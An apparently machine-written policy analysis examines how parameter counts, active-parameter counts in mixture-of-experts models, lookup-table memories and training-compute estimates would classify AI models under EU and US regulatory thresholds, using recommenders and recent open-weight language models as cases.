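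The model's training compute is far below the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission derived from recital 98. The training set has about 4.2 billion examples, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). By the rule of six, one pass over them takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the Commission's figure. NVIDIA's fastest entry in the June 2026 round of MLPerf trained the model in 40 seconds.

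Commercial recommenders can be much larger. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that the embedding tables in the advertising systems of the Chinese search company Baidu take up 10 TB. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 2.5 trillion parameters.

### How developers choose the number of rows

The figure of 26 billion is partly an engineering choice. The Criteo data contain around 800 million distinct categorical values, and giving each its own row would bring the tables to about 100 billion parameters. The MLPerf model caps each table at 40 million rows, so many values in the five largest tables share a row. With a cap of one million rows, the model would have the same layers but only about 927 million parameters.

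Developers can limit the number of rows in several ways. One is hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each value a row number within the permitted range, and values with the same number share a row. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* uses hashing to put all 26 features into a single table. Another is to give a value its own row only if it occurs often enough. NVIDIA offers three versions of the recommender that differ in this frequency threshold, with 4.2 billion, 22.8 billion and 113 billion parameters. All three learn the same task from the same records, but the smallest fits on one graphics chip with 32 GB of memory, while the largest needs eight with 80 GB each.

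Developers can also keep a separate vector for every value without storing every vector in full. For example, a developer could replace a table with six rows of four numbers, 24 parameters in all, with a single list of eight numbers. A fixed formula assigns each row two places on the list. Row 1 might take its first half from positions 3 and 4 and its second half from positions 7 and 8, while row 2 takes positions 3 and 4 and then positions 1 and 2. The two rows share half their numbers but are still different. The model now has eight parameters instead of 24, and the formula takes up almost no space. When training corrects row 1, it also changes half of row 2, so the shared numbers have to work for both rows.

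Aditya Desai and Anshumali Shrivastava of Rice University applied this method to the original MLPerf recommender in *The trade-offs of model size in large recommendation models* (NeurIPS 2022). They split each row into four chunks of 32 numbers and trained the model with strips of different lengths. The shortest successful strip takes up 10 MB and has about one number for every 78 rows of the original tables.

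They measured quality by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked example higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the MLPerf target for this model is 0.8025. The table shows how much training each version needed to reach the target. Dividing each version's size by four bytes per parameter gives its parameter total, which includes the dense part.

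| Size of tables | Total parameters | Passes over the data | Training time relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 26 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 1 GB | 264 million | 1.9 | 1.19 |
| 100 MB | 29 million | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| 10 MB | 5 million | About 4.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 MB | 3 million | Not reached in 15 | – |

The version with 10 MB of embedding tables has about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the original and reaches the same target. It needs about 4.5 times as many passes through layers of the same size, so its training compute is about 4.5 times higher. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders by parameter count and by training compute. The smaller model trains in about the same time as the original only because it fits on a single chip, which avoids the delays of sending table rows between chips. It made predictions for 89 million test examples in 97 seconds on one chip, while the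 original took 203 seconds on eight.

As a theoretical explanation, Desai and Shrivastava prove that the number of parameters needed to approximate a table within a given error grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rows. But the proof assumes that the table's largest singular value, which measures how far the table can stretch a vector, stays bounded as the table grows. If new rows are similar in magnitude to the old ones, this value grows at least with the square root of the number of rows. The bound then guarantees no compression, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

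This evidence covers only one measure of quality on one dataset, however, and an average such as AUC could hide worse predictions for rare users and products. Desai and Shrivastava tested six recommender designs on a smaller Criteo dataset and found that they largely maintained their quality with tables a thousand times smaller. With tables ten thousand times smaller, all six had a slightly lower AUC than the originals. *Random Offset Block Embedding Array (ROBE) for CriteoTB Benchmark MLPerf DLRM Model* (2021), which introduced the chunk method, had already reported the thousandfold reduction on the larger dataset.

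Other methods shrink tables less. *RecScale* (Supercomputing System AI Lab, 2025) reports that a form of hashing made a model 28 times smaller and lowered its AUC by 0.2%. A company might well care about that loss, because *Wukong* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of about the same size between two competing designs on the Criteo data. The lab recovered most of the lost AUC by keeping full rows for the most frequent values, which still left the model 26.6 times smaller. At that ratio, the MLPerf recommender would have just under a billion parameters.

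The parameter count is still easy to check. An auditor can establish beyond doubt that one version has 113 billion parameters and another has 5 million. But both predict clicks from the same records, so a rule about what people see online would have the same reason to cover either.

### What extra rows add

If each row made a recommender noticeably better, the total would still mean something within this family of models. Ardalani, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models*, tested this at Meta. They trained click-prediction models that varied a thousandfold in size and a thousandfold in data. They enlarged the models by adding rows, widening the rows or widening the layers, and fitted the error on new data to a curve:

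error = αx⁻ᵝ + γ

Here x is the amount of data, compute or parameters, α and β describe how fast the error falls, and γ is the error that remains however large x becomes. The models were still on the steep part of the curve for data and compute, but on the flat part for parameters, regardless of how the researchers had enlarged them. With compute held fixed, models with more parameters did worse than smaller models trained on more data.

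More rows help a model whose tables are small for the amount of data, because fewer values share each row. But companies had gone far beyond that stage. Ardalani and colleagues report that recommenders at Facebook grew 20-fold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, while their training data grew 2.4-fold. The study covers only one basic design and a single pass over the data, so it doesn't show that every recommender stops improving with size.

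Zhang and colleagues, also at Meta, explain why tables have this limit. A lookup treats each feature separately, so a user's row is the same whichever advertisement the user is looking at. Suppose that runners click on shoe advertisements mainly just after payday. To use this pattern, the model has to combine three features in the layers after the lookup. Extra rows can distinguish more users and advertisements, but they don't change those layers. The dot products in the classical design compare only two features at a time, so the output network has to handle any more complex combinations.

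The Wukong recommender adds capacity in its layers rather than its embedding tables. Each layer combines the results of the one before, so one layer can capture combinations of up to two features, two layers up to four, and three layers up to eight. On an internal dataset with 146 billion examples and 720 features, the model kept improving as compute per example rose a hundredfold, past 100 billion FLOP. Size is a better guide to quality in this kind of recommender than in those that grow mainly through their embedding tables, but the relevant size is that of the layers. The newest MLPerf recommender follows the same trend, with 20 times the memory of its predecessor but 6,500 times the compute per prediction.

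The claim that larger models are more capable is therefore reasonable for language models of similar design. But a classical recommender's total parameter count mostly reflects how many users and items have their own rows in the embedding tables, so it gives no basis for comparing the recommender with a language model.

### The conditions beside the number

One defense of parameter clauses is that none of them uses the number alone. The criteria in Recital 98 also include generality and self-supervised training on a large amount of data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of H.R. 8094, a foundation model must have broad training data and produce outputs for more than one task. The MLPerf recommender is trained on labelled clicks and outputs only the probability of another click. It clearly fails these tests, and would have failed the similar ones in the revoked executive order.

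The reply is correct, and it means that no current parameter clause wrongly includes a classical recommender. When a definition requires a model to meet several conditions, each condition can only exclude models. If Congress deleted the billion-parameter threshold from H.R. 8094, the recommender would still fall outside the definition because of the other conditions. In practice, the threshold affects only small general models, which meet the other conditions but have fewer than a billion parameters.

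This makes classification depend heavily on words like "broad", which are harder to apply than a number. A recommender on a popular website would meet the bill's parameter figure and its separate test of more than 10 million monthly users, so only the wording about data and tasks would exclude it. That wording is easy to apply to a model that predicts clicks, but harder to apply if a company builds its recommender around a language model. Annex XIII of the AI Act could raise the same difficulty, because an official who considered the number of parameters without asking how many were in embedding tables could greatly overestimate such a model.

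### Capable models below the minimum

The parameter clause excludes small general models. This is a mistake only if they can do what the rule is meant to prevent, in which case no other condition in the same definition can include them.

NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists training results for the recommender next to those for two language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which have about 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both language models can answer questions about chemistry and write computer programs, but they have fewer parameters than the recommender, which predicts clicks. Any minimum parameter count that includes either language model therefore also includes the recommender. The "tens of billions" in Executive Order 14110 excluded Llama 3.1 8B regardless of its capabilities, and may have excluded GPT-OSS-20B too, depending on how one reads "tens".

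Raising the minimum parameter count enough to exclude Meta's 12-trillion-parameter recommenders would also exclude the largest language models in the suite, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters).

A minimum of one billion parameters leaves out far fewer capable models. How many depends on what developers can achieve with fewer parameters than that, which changes over time, partly because of distillation. A threshold that excludes only weak models when it is set may exclude some capable ones a few years later. Lowering it would include them, but the lower it is, the more the classification depends on the other conditions.

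## Active parameters, mixture-of-experts models and lookup memories

A legislator could exclude recommenders from a parameter clause by counting only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process one token or example. The MLPerf recommender's count would fall from 26 billion to about 16 million. But the counts of most leading open-weight language models (those whose weights anyone can download) would fall too, because they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only active parameters is an improvement only if the other 634 billion add little to what the model can do.

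### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In a transformer, attention layers relate tokens to one another, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its feed-forward layers into many smaller networks, the experts. For each token, such a layer works in four steps:

1. The router, a small layer with one output per expert, computes a score for every expert from the token's vector.
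2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert transforms the vector.
4. The layer multiplies each result by a weight based on that expert's score and adds the results together.

The layer's output is g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, where x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, and gᵢ is its weight. The weight is zero for every expert that the layer didn't select, so the computer skips those experts. Suppose a layer gives its four experts scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for a token and runs the two with the highest scores, experts 1 and 3. Many models rescale the selected scores to add up to one, which gives weights of 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 and 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33.

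During training, a router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn very little. Developers often prevent this by adding a correction to each expert's score before the router selects experts. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the delivery company Meituan, describes a correction that rises when an expert has received fewer tokens than its target share and falls when it has received more. If expert 4 in the example had a correction of 0.15, its score would rise from 0.2 to 0.35, and the router would select it ahead of expert 3. The weights would still come from the original scores, giving 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for expert 1 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for expert 4.

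Many models also have shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The layer adds their output to the weighted sum.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, applies this design on a very large scale. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, gives the dimensions of one expert layer. The router turns a token's 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert, and the layer selects 16 experts. Each selected expert works on a version of the token compressed to 3,584 numbers. An expert has three arrays of 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million parameters, so the 896 experts in one layer hold 29.6 billion. A token uses about 530 million of these, plus 132 million in two shared experts.

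Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, 92 of which have experts, and gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The dimensions above imply that the experts behind the routers contain about 2.72 trillion of the total parameters but only 49 billion of the active ones. The shared experts contain another 12 billion active parameters, and the remaining 43 billion are mostly in attention and other parts that every token passes through.

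### Total and active counts of open-weight models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The Alibaba Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) give total and active parameter counts for other recent models. The K2-Horizon model names include both counts.

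| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | 560 billion | 18.6 to 31.3 billion, 27 billion on average |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion, plus 51 billion in lookup tables | 6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion when reading a prompt, 16 billion when writing |
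| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion |

When generating text, these models use between 2% and 6% of their stored parameters. All of them exceed the one-billion-parameter threshold in recital 98 and H.R. 8094, whether total or active parameters are counted. The choice would matter under a minimum in the tens of billions, like the one in the revoked Executive Order 14110. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would easily meet that minimum on its total parameters, but not on its 6 billion active parameters.

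### What counts as active

No law defines active parameters, and developers count them in different ways. The total parameter count and the number of experts aren't enough to calculate the active count. Before Kimi K3's weights were released, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters, less than half the true figure. The estimate is exactly 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, so it probably came from applying the fraction of experts used per token to the whole model, including the parts that every token uses.

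Conventions for counting active parameters differ on whether to include the embedding table at the input. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active by NVIDIA's convention, which excludes this table, and 3.75 billion are active if the table is included. NVIDIA's convention reflects the computation more closely, because the model reads only one row of 2,688 numbers for each token, from a table of about 438 million. The output layer is the same size, but the model multiplies by all of it to score every possible next token, so it belongs in the active count. Excluding it as well would reduce the 3.31 billion to about 2.9 billion.

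In small models, the input embedding table can account for most of the active parameters. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts designs in very small models and lists parameter counts with and without embeddings for each. Its "50M" model has 4.6 million active parameters without embeddings and 52.7 million with them. In the version with the most experts, the total parameter count is 48 times the active count if both exclude embeddings, but five times if both include them.

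Routers have a much smaller effect. They run for every token, so there is no good reason to leave them out of the active count, but in Kimi K3 they total only about 590 million parameters, or 0.6% of that count.

In some models, the number of active parameters also depends on the token. LongCat-Flash selects 12 experts per token from a pool that includes zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. A token routed to several of these uses fewer parameters, and the router learns during training which tokens to give more computation. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* compares this design with one that always uses 6 billion parameters. The flexible version used between 4.2 and 7.0 billion parameters per token, required the same compute on average, and had consistently lower prediction error. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*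 (2026) describes other designs that vary computation, including one with experts of different sizes.

A threshold of 25 billion active parameters would therefore lie inside LongCat-Flash's range, so the law would have to specify whether it means the average, maximum or minimum count. The average is the most useful, because it determines how much computation a long text takes, and Meituan kept the average number of working experts within 1% of its target during training.

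DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two active parameter counts, 8 billion for prompt tokens and 16 billion for the tokens it generates. The whole prompt goes through the first 20 layers, but nearly all of its tokens skip most of the work in the last 20. Each generated token goes through all 40. When a user submits long documents and gets short answers, the model therefore runs mostly with 8 billion active parameters.

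All these figures are for one token at a time. A server usually processes many tokens together, and different tokens use different experts. If every token in Kimi K3 selected its 16 experts at random, n tokens would on average use a share 1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ of a layer's experts:

| Tokens processed together | Share of a layer's experts in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 256 | 99% |

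Real routers distribute tokens among experts less evenly than random assignment would, so it would take somewhat more tokens to reach these shares. But a company serving hundreds of users still needs the whole model in memory and reads nearly all of it at every step. The active parameter count measures arithmetic per token and is a poor guide to the equipment needed to run the model.

A workable legal definition would count the parameters used in multiplications when the model generates a token, averaged over a stated sample of text. The count would include the router, the shared experts and the output layer, but not lookup tables. It would take more work to check than a total, which an auditor can calculate from the weights file alone. The auditor would also need to know how many experts the model selects and, for a model like LongCat-Flash, whose active parameter count varies by token,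 would have to run the model on the sample.

### Ability at a fixed active count

The most direct test of the measure holds active parameters and training data constant and varies only total parameters. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University trained four language models this way in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Each has 3.8 billion active parameters, excluding token embeddings, and was trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The first model is dense. The second has 72 experts per layer, of which it selects six, plus two shared experts. The other two have fewer experts and store some of their parameters in lookup tables. The scores are percentages.

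| | Dense | Experts only | Experts and tables | Experts and larger tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
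| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

A threshold based on active parameters would classify these models the same way. Yet the mixture-of-experts model does better than the dense one on every test, and solves 58% of the mathematics problems compared with the dense model's 36%. The idle parameters therefore contribute to performance, at least in models of this size.

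Other studies hold training compute constant and let the active count change. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits prediction error to a formula based on one in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025):

error = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is total parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is sparsity, which rises as more of the model stays idle. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term falls as total parameters increase, and the third rises as the active share shrinks, so neither count determines the error by itself. The study calculated the best model at different levels of sparsity for each of five compute budgets. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and lower error. If developers follow this result, their models will improve while their active parameter counts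 fall.

The gain from adding experts has limits. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, trained models with 280 million active parameters and varying numbers of experts on 300 billion tokens. Error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of total to active parameters, so each equal improvement required more extra experts than the last. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, learning the details of particular examples at the expense of general patterns. A developer without enough fresh text would therefore gain less from a large total parameter count.

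Comparisons between finished models support the same conclusion, though the models differ in much more than size. At its release, the 375B-A23B model in *K2-Horizon* ranked first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding benchmarks, with fewer active parameters than all but one of the models it was compared against. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat its predecessor, which has 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. It has about a third of its predecessor's active parameters and took about a ninth of the training compute. The Qwen team credits the architecture and the training method, neither of which affects a parameter count in any simple way.

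Some researchers expect extra experts to improve a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning, because they add room to store facts but each token still passes through the same number of layers. If they are right, an active-parameter trigger would be least reliable as a measure of what a model knows, which matters for a rule about weapons knowledge.

The results from Cheng and colleagues don't show such a pattern. Switching from the dense model to the one with experts corrected 24% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA and 5% on PopQA, which tests obscure facts, compared with 36% on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 14% on BBH. Two models and a handful of tests can't settle the matter, particularly since mathematics problems also require remembered methods. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* provides a little evidence for the pattern, reporting that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks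 that need expert knowledge, although it keeps up with them on standard agentic benchmarks.

### The square-root rule

By an informal rule of thumb, a mixture-of-experts model performs about as well as a dense model with √(total × active) parameters. For DeepSeek-V3 this is √(671 × 37), or about 158 billion, which is 4.3 times its active count and less than a quarter of its total. For Kimi K3 it is about 540 billion.

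The rule correctly places a model's ability between what its total and active parameter counts suggest, but experiments show a more complicated relationship. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) uses more than 300 trained models to measure how much less compute a mixture-of-experts model needs than a dense model of equal performance. This advantage follows a power law in the share of the model that is active, as the square-root rule also implies. But the advantage also depends on the compute budget and, to a lesser extent, on the size of the experts. The rule has no term for either, so it gives a model the same advantage however much compute is used to train it. A 17.5-billion-parameter model that the researchers designed with their formula needed less than a seventh of the compute of its dense equivalent.

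The rule also fails across generations of models. Under it, the older Qwen model is equivalent to a dense model with 82 billion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to one with 27 billion, or 33 billion if the lookup tables count. Yet the two models score about the same on the benchmarks. Combining the counts gives a fairer comparison of models trained in similar ways, but it can't serve as a stable threshold for ability.

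### Language models with lookup tables

Some recent language models store part of their parameters in tables that resemble a recommender's. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025 for phones and laptops, has separate embedding tables for its layers. Google calls its two versions E2B and E4B, for 2 and 4 billion "effective" parameters, although they store about 5 and 8 billion. Most of the parameters left out of the effective count are in the per-layer tables, which a device can keep outside its fastest memory. The effective count describes the model's memory needs and differs from both the total and the active parameter counts.

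Liu and colleagues tested a version of per-layer embedding in which each layer has a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's row depends only on that token and replaces the result of one of the layer's multiplications. At equal size, this design did worse than tables whose rows stand for n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, such as a name or phrase that spans several tokens.

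DeepSeek's version, called Engram, comes from the work of Cheng and colleagues. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it works as follows:

1. The model takes the last two, three and four tokens of the text so far. It first merges variants such as upper and lower case, which leaves 99,092 distinct tokens.
2. There are nearly 10 billion possible pairs of these tokens, and far more triples, so they can't all have their own rows. The model uses hashing, as many recommenders do. Eight formulas assign each of the three sequences to rows in eight separate tables, so that two sequences that share a row in one table probably don't in the others.
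3. The model reads the resulting 24 rows, each with 256 numbers.
4. It compares them with its current representation of the text and computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate before adding it, so a row that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gate with the question of who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The gate's value is 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". With its tables intact, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess. After the researchers compressed the tables to about one bit per number, it named Ellen Gilchrist.

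The model does this in two of its layers, so for each token it reads 12,288 of the 196 billion numbers in its tables, or one in 16 million. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reads 2,560 of its 51 billion. An active parameter count therefore leaves out almost all of the tables, as it does with a recommender. The developer can also enlarge the tables without slowing the model much. The row addresses depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory in advance, and Cheng and colleagues found that keeping a 100-billion-parameter table there slowed the model by less than 3%.

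Total counts include the tables in principle, but developers don't all report them in the same way. The 68.5 billion parameters of Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite include 31.4 billion in n-gram tables, while Alibaba and DeepSeek list the tables separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the model a third of the total parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. That ratio holds only for the 552 billion parameters outside the tables. With the tables, the model is nearly half the size of V4-Pro. The tables make up 26% of the model's parameters but 40% of its file size, because DeepSeek stores them with more bits per parameter than most of the model.

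### What the tables add

Chen and colleagues set every number in the tables to zero and retested the models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 percentage points on PopQA, about 70% of its score, 14.4 points on TriviaQA, and 8.1 points on CMMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions. Its answers were still well formed, but many of the facts were wrong. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 12.9, 9.7 and 4.5 points on the same tests.

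This shows where the trained model keeps its facts, not how much the tables improved it. A model trained without tables would have stored many of the same facts in its experts. In the experiment with 3.8 billion active parameters, replacing some experts with tables of the same total size raised the PopQA score only from 19.2 to 19.4.

Three research groups have compared experts and tables at the same total size. Their results disagree:

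| Study | Share of parameters in tables | Change from experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 21% | MMLU from 57.4 to 60.4, BBH from 50.9 to 55.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 46% | MMLU from 64.8 to 64.0, BBH from 38.5 to 43.7 |
| Qwen team | 25% | MMLU from 68.3 to 67.7, BBH from 65.7 to 65.5 |

Cheng and colleagues found the lowest prediction error when tables took 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters. Moving all of them into tables made the model worse, because tables can't perform calculations that depend on context. Liu and colleagues recommend putting at most half of the total parameters into tables, and only in a model that already has many experts. The Qwen team also found the lowest error at 25%, but saw no clear gain on benchmarks at 10, 25 or 50%. Different designs or training data could explain the disagreement. In all three studies, putting a moderate share of parameters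 in tables worked about as well as putting those parameters in experts, or better.

Adding tables on top of an existing model helps more consistently. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, n-gram tables with 20 times as many entries as the vocabulary raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 32.5 to 37.4. With 200 times as many, it was back down to 35.3, although prediction error had continued to fall. Scores on C-Eval, another set of Chinese exam questions, rose at every step, from 66.9 without tables to 74.9 with the largest. (The active count barely changed in any of these tests.)

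There is more reason to count table parameters in a language model than in a classical recommender. A language model's tables hold knowledge that it uses in its answers, although their value levels off on some tasks. Most of the rows in the recommender's tables were redundant, and a version with tables thousands of times smaller met the same target.

Excluding all lookup tables from the total, to deal with recommenders, would still have little effect on how other models are classified at present. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's count would fall from 748 billion to 552 billion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's from 176 billion to 125 billion, but neither model's classification would change under any parameter clause in current law. The exclusion would reduce the MLPerf recommender's count as much as counting only active parameters does, but the totals for mixture-of-experts models would still include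 all their experts.

### Which models an active-parameter trigger would select

Suppose a rule is meant to cover highly capable general models and applies to any model that averages at least 20 billion active parameters while generating text. It would cover Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V3, LongCat-Flash and K2-Horizon. It would wrongly miss Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which its developer says matches closed frontier models on standard agentic benchmarks. Yet it would cover the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a dense model from 2023 that is far weaker than either of the models it misses.

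Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because a threshold low enough to include Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (below 6 billion) would also include the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Total parameters put these four language models in a more sensible order, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next second and the Llama 2 models last. That advantage would disappear for a dense model that matched them through better training. A threshold on total parameters high enough to single out the leading language models would also still include the largest recommenders.

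An active count works better as a low minimum. If recital 98 referred to a billion active parameters, the MLPerf recommender would fall below the threshold by a factor of 60, even in the version that stores 113 billion parameters. Every open-weight language model in the table of total and active counts would still meet it, as would LongCat-Flash-Lite, which uses at least 2.9 billion parameters per token. The recital's other criteria already exclude the recommender, but officials would no longer have to rely on them alone. Language models with fewer than a billion parameters would still be missed.

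The same minimum would be a mistake in a rule about what people see online, because it would exclude the recommenders the rule is meant to cover. It also would not exclude all recommenders for long. A large enough model of the Wukong type, which grows mainly by enlarging its layers, could pass a billion active parameters while still only predicting clicks.

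## Training compute as the trigger

The number of active parameters already affects how the law classifies a model, because it determines how much computation each training token takes. Developers estimate their total training compute, although legislators write thresholds as if developers knew it exactly. With the wrong formula, the estimate can be off by a factor of 18 for a mixture-of-experts model and more than 6,000 for a recommender.

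The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes how to estimate training compute from either the chips used or the model's design. Providers may use either method, or another, as long as they document their assumptions and judge the estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The margin can affect classification only for models about this close to a threshold.

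### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Time is in seconds, peak speed is in FLOP per second for one chip, and utilisation is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of an image generator reported using 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, which gives 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

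Utilisation is the hardest of the four for outsiders to know. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. The Commission also assumed 50% for a language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours on the faster H100, and calculated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which looks too high. By the rule of six, a dense model of this size would need about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. Even at 20% utilisation, it would need 44 trillion. The chip-hours probably included other work, such as running a second model to help with training.

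Chips also perform some operations that providers may leave out of their compute totals. To save memory, training software often discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6, an increase of one third. The guidelines exclude this repeated work, along with the compute for testing a model and for failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. A provider that estimates compute from chip usage has to subtract all of it.

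### Counting from the model's design

The architecture method multiplies the number of passes made during training by the number of operations in a full pass, forward and backward. It works for any neural network, but someone has to count the operations in each layer. The Commission offers the rule of six as a shortcut, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It says the shortcut may be used for "some dense" large language models with the transformer design. The shortcut therefore doesn't apply to mixture-of-experts models, which aren't dense, or to recommenders, which are neither dense nor language models.

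The number of passes can also be much larger than the number of training examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. A count based on training examples would miss more than 99% of this compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search in training compute, because it produced games suited to the program's own current level of play, which would be much less useful to another model. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same problem, since a model may write many answers for each update to its parameters.

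When developers disclose enough information to use both methods, the results are usually close. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring both estimates and using the geometric mean. For estimates of 1 and 1.4, that mean is about 1.18, which is within 30% of either. The Commission asks for only one estimate, but a second would be a useful check, because a large gap between the two usually means that someone has misunderstood the model or left something out.

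Under the guidelines, every floating-point operation counts equally, whatever its precision. A chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so lower precision shortens training without reducing the count. The EU's definition mentions only floating-point operations, whereas California's also includes integer operations, which would matter if developers began to train with integer arithmetic.

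### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of parameter count

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the rule of six gives two very different answers for it:

- with active parameters, 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP;
- with total parameters, 6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between them, and a margin of 30% can't bridge the gap.

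The hardware method shows that the lower estimate, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is the right one. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would need about 46 days to reach the lower estimate and more than two years to reach the higher one, 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and the higher estimate would take over a year even with 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

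The guidelines have no separate rule for mixture-of-experts models, but their general method counts the operations a computer performs, so idle experts add nothing to the total. Erben and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they advise counting only active parameters. They also count only half the parameters under a finer kind of sparsity, in which the developer sets the other half of each small group to zero so that specialised chips can skip them.

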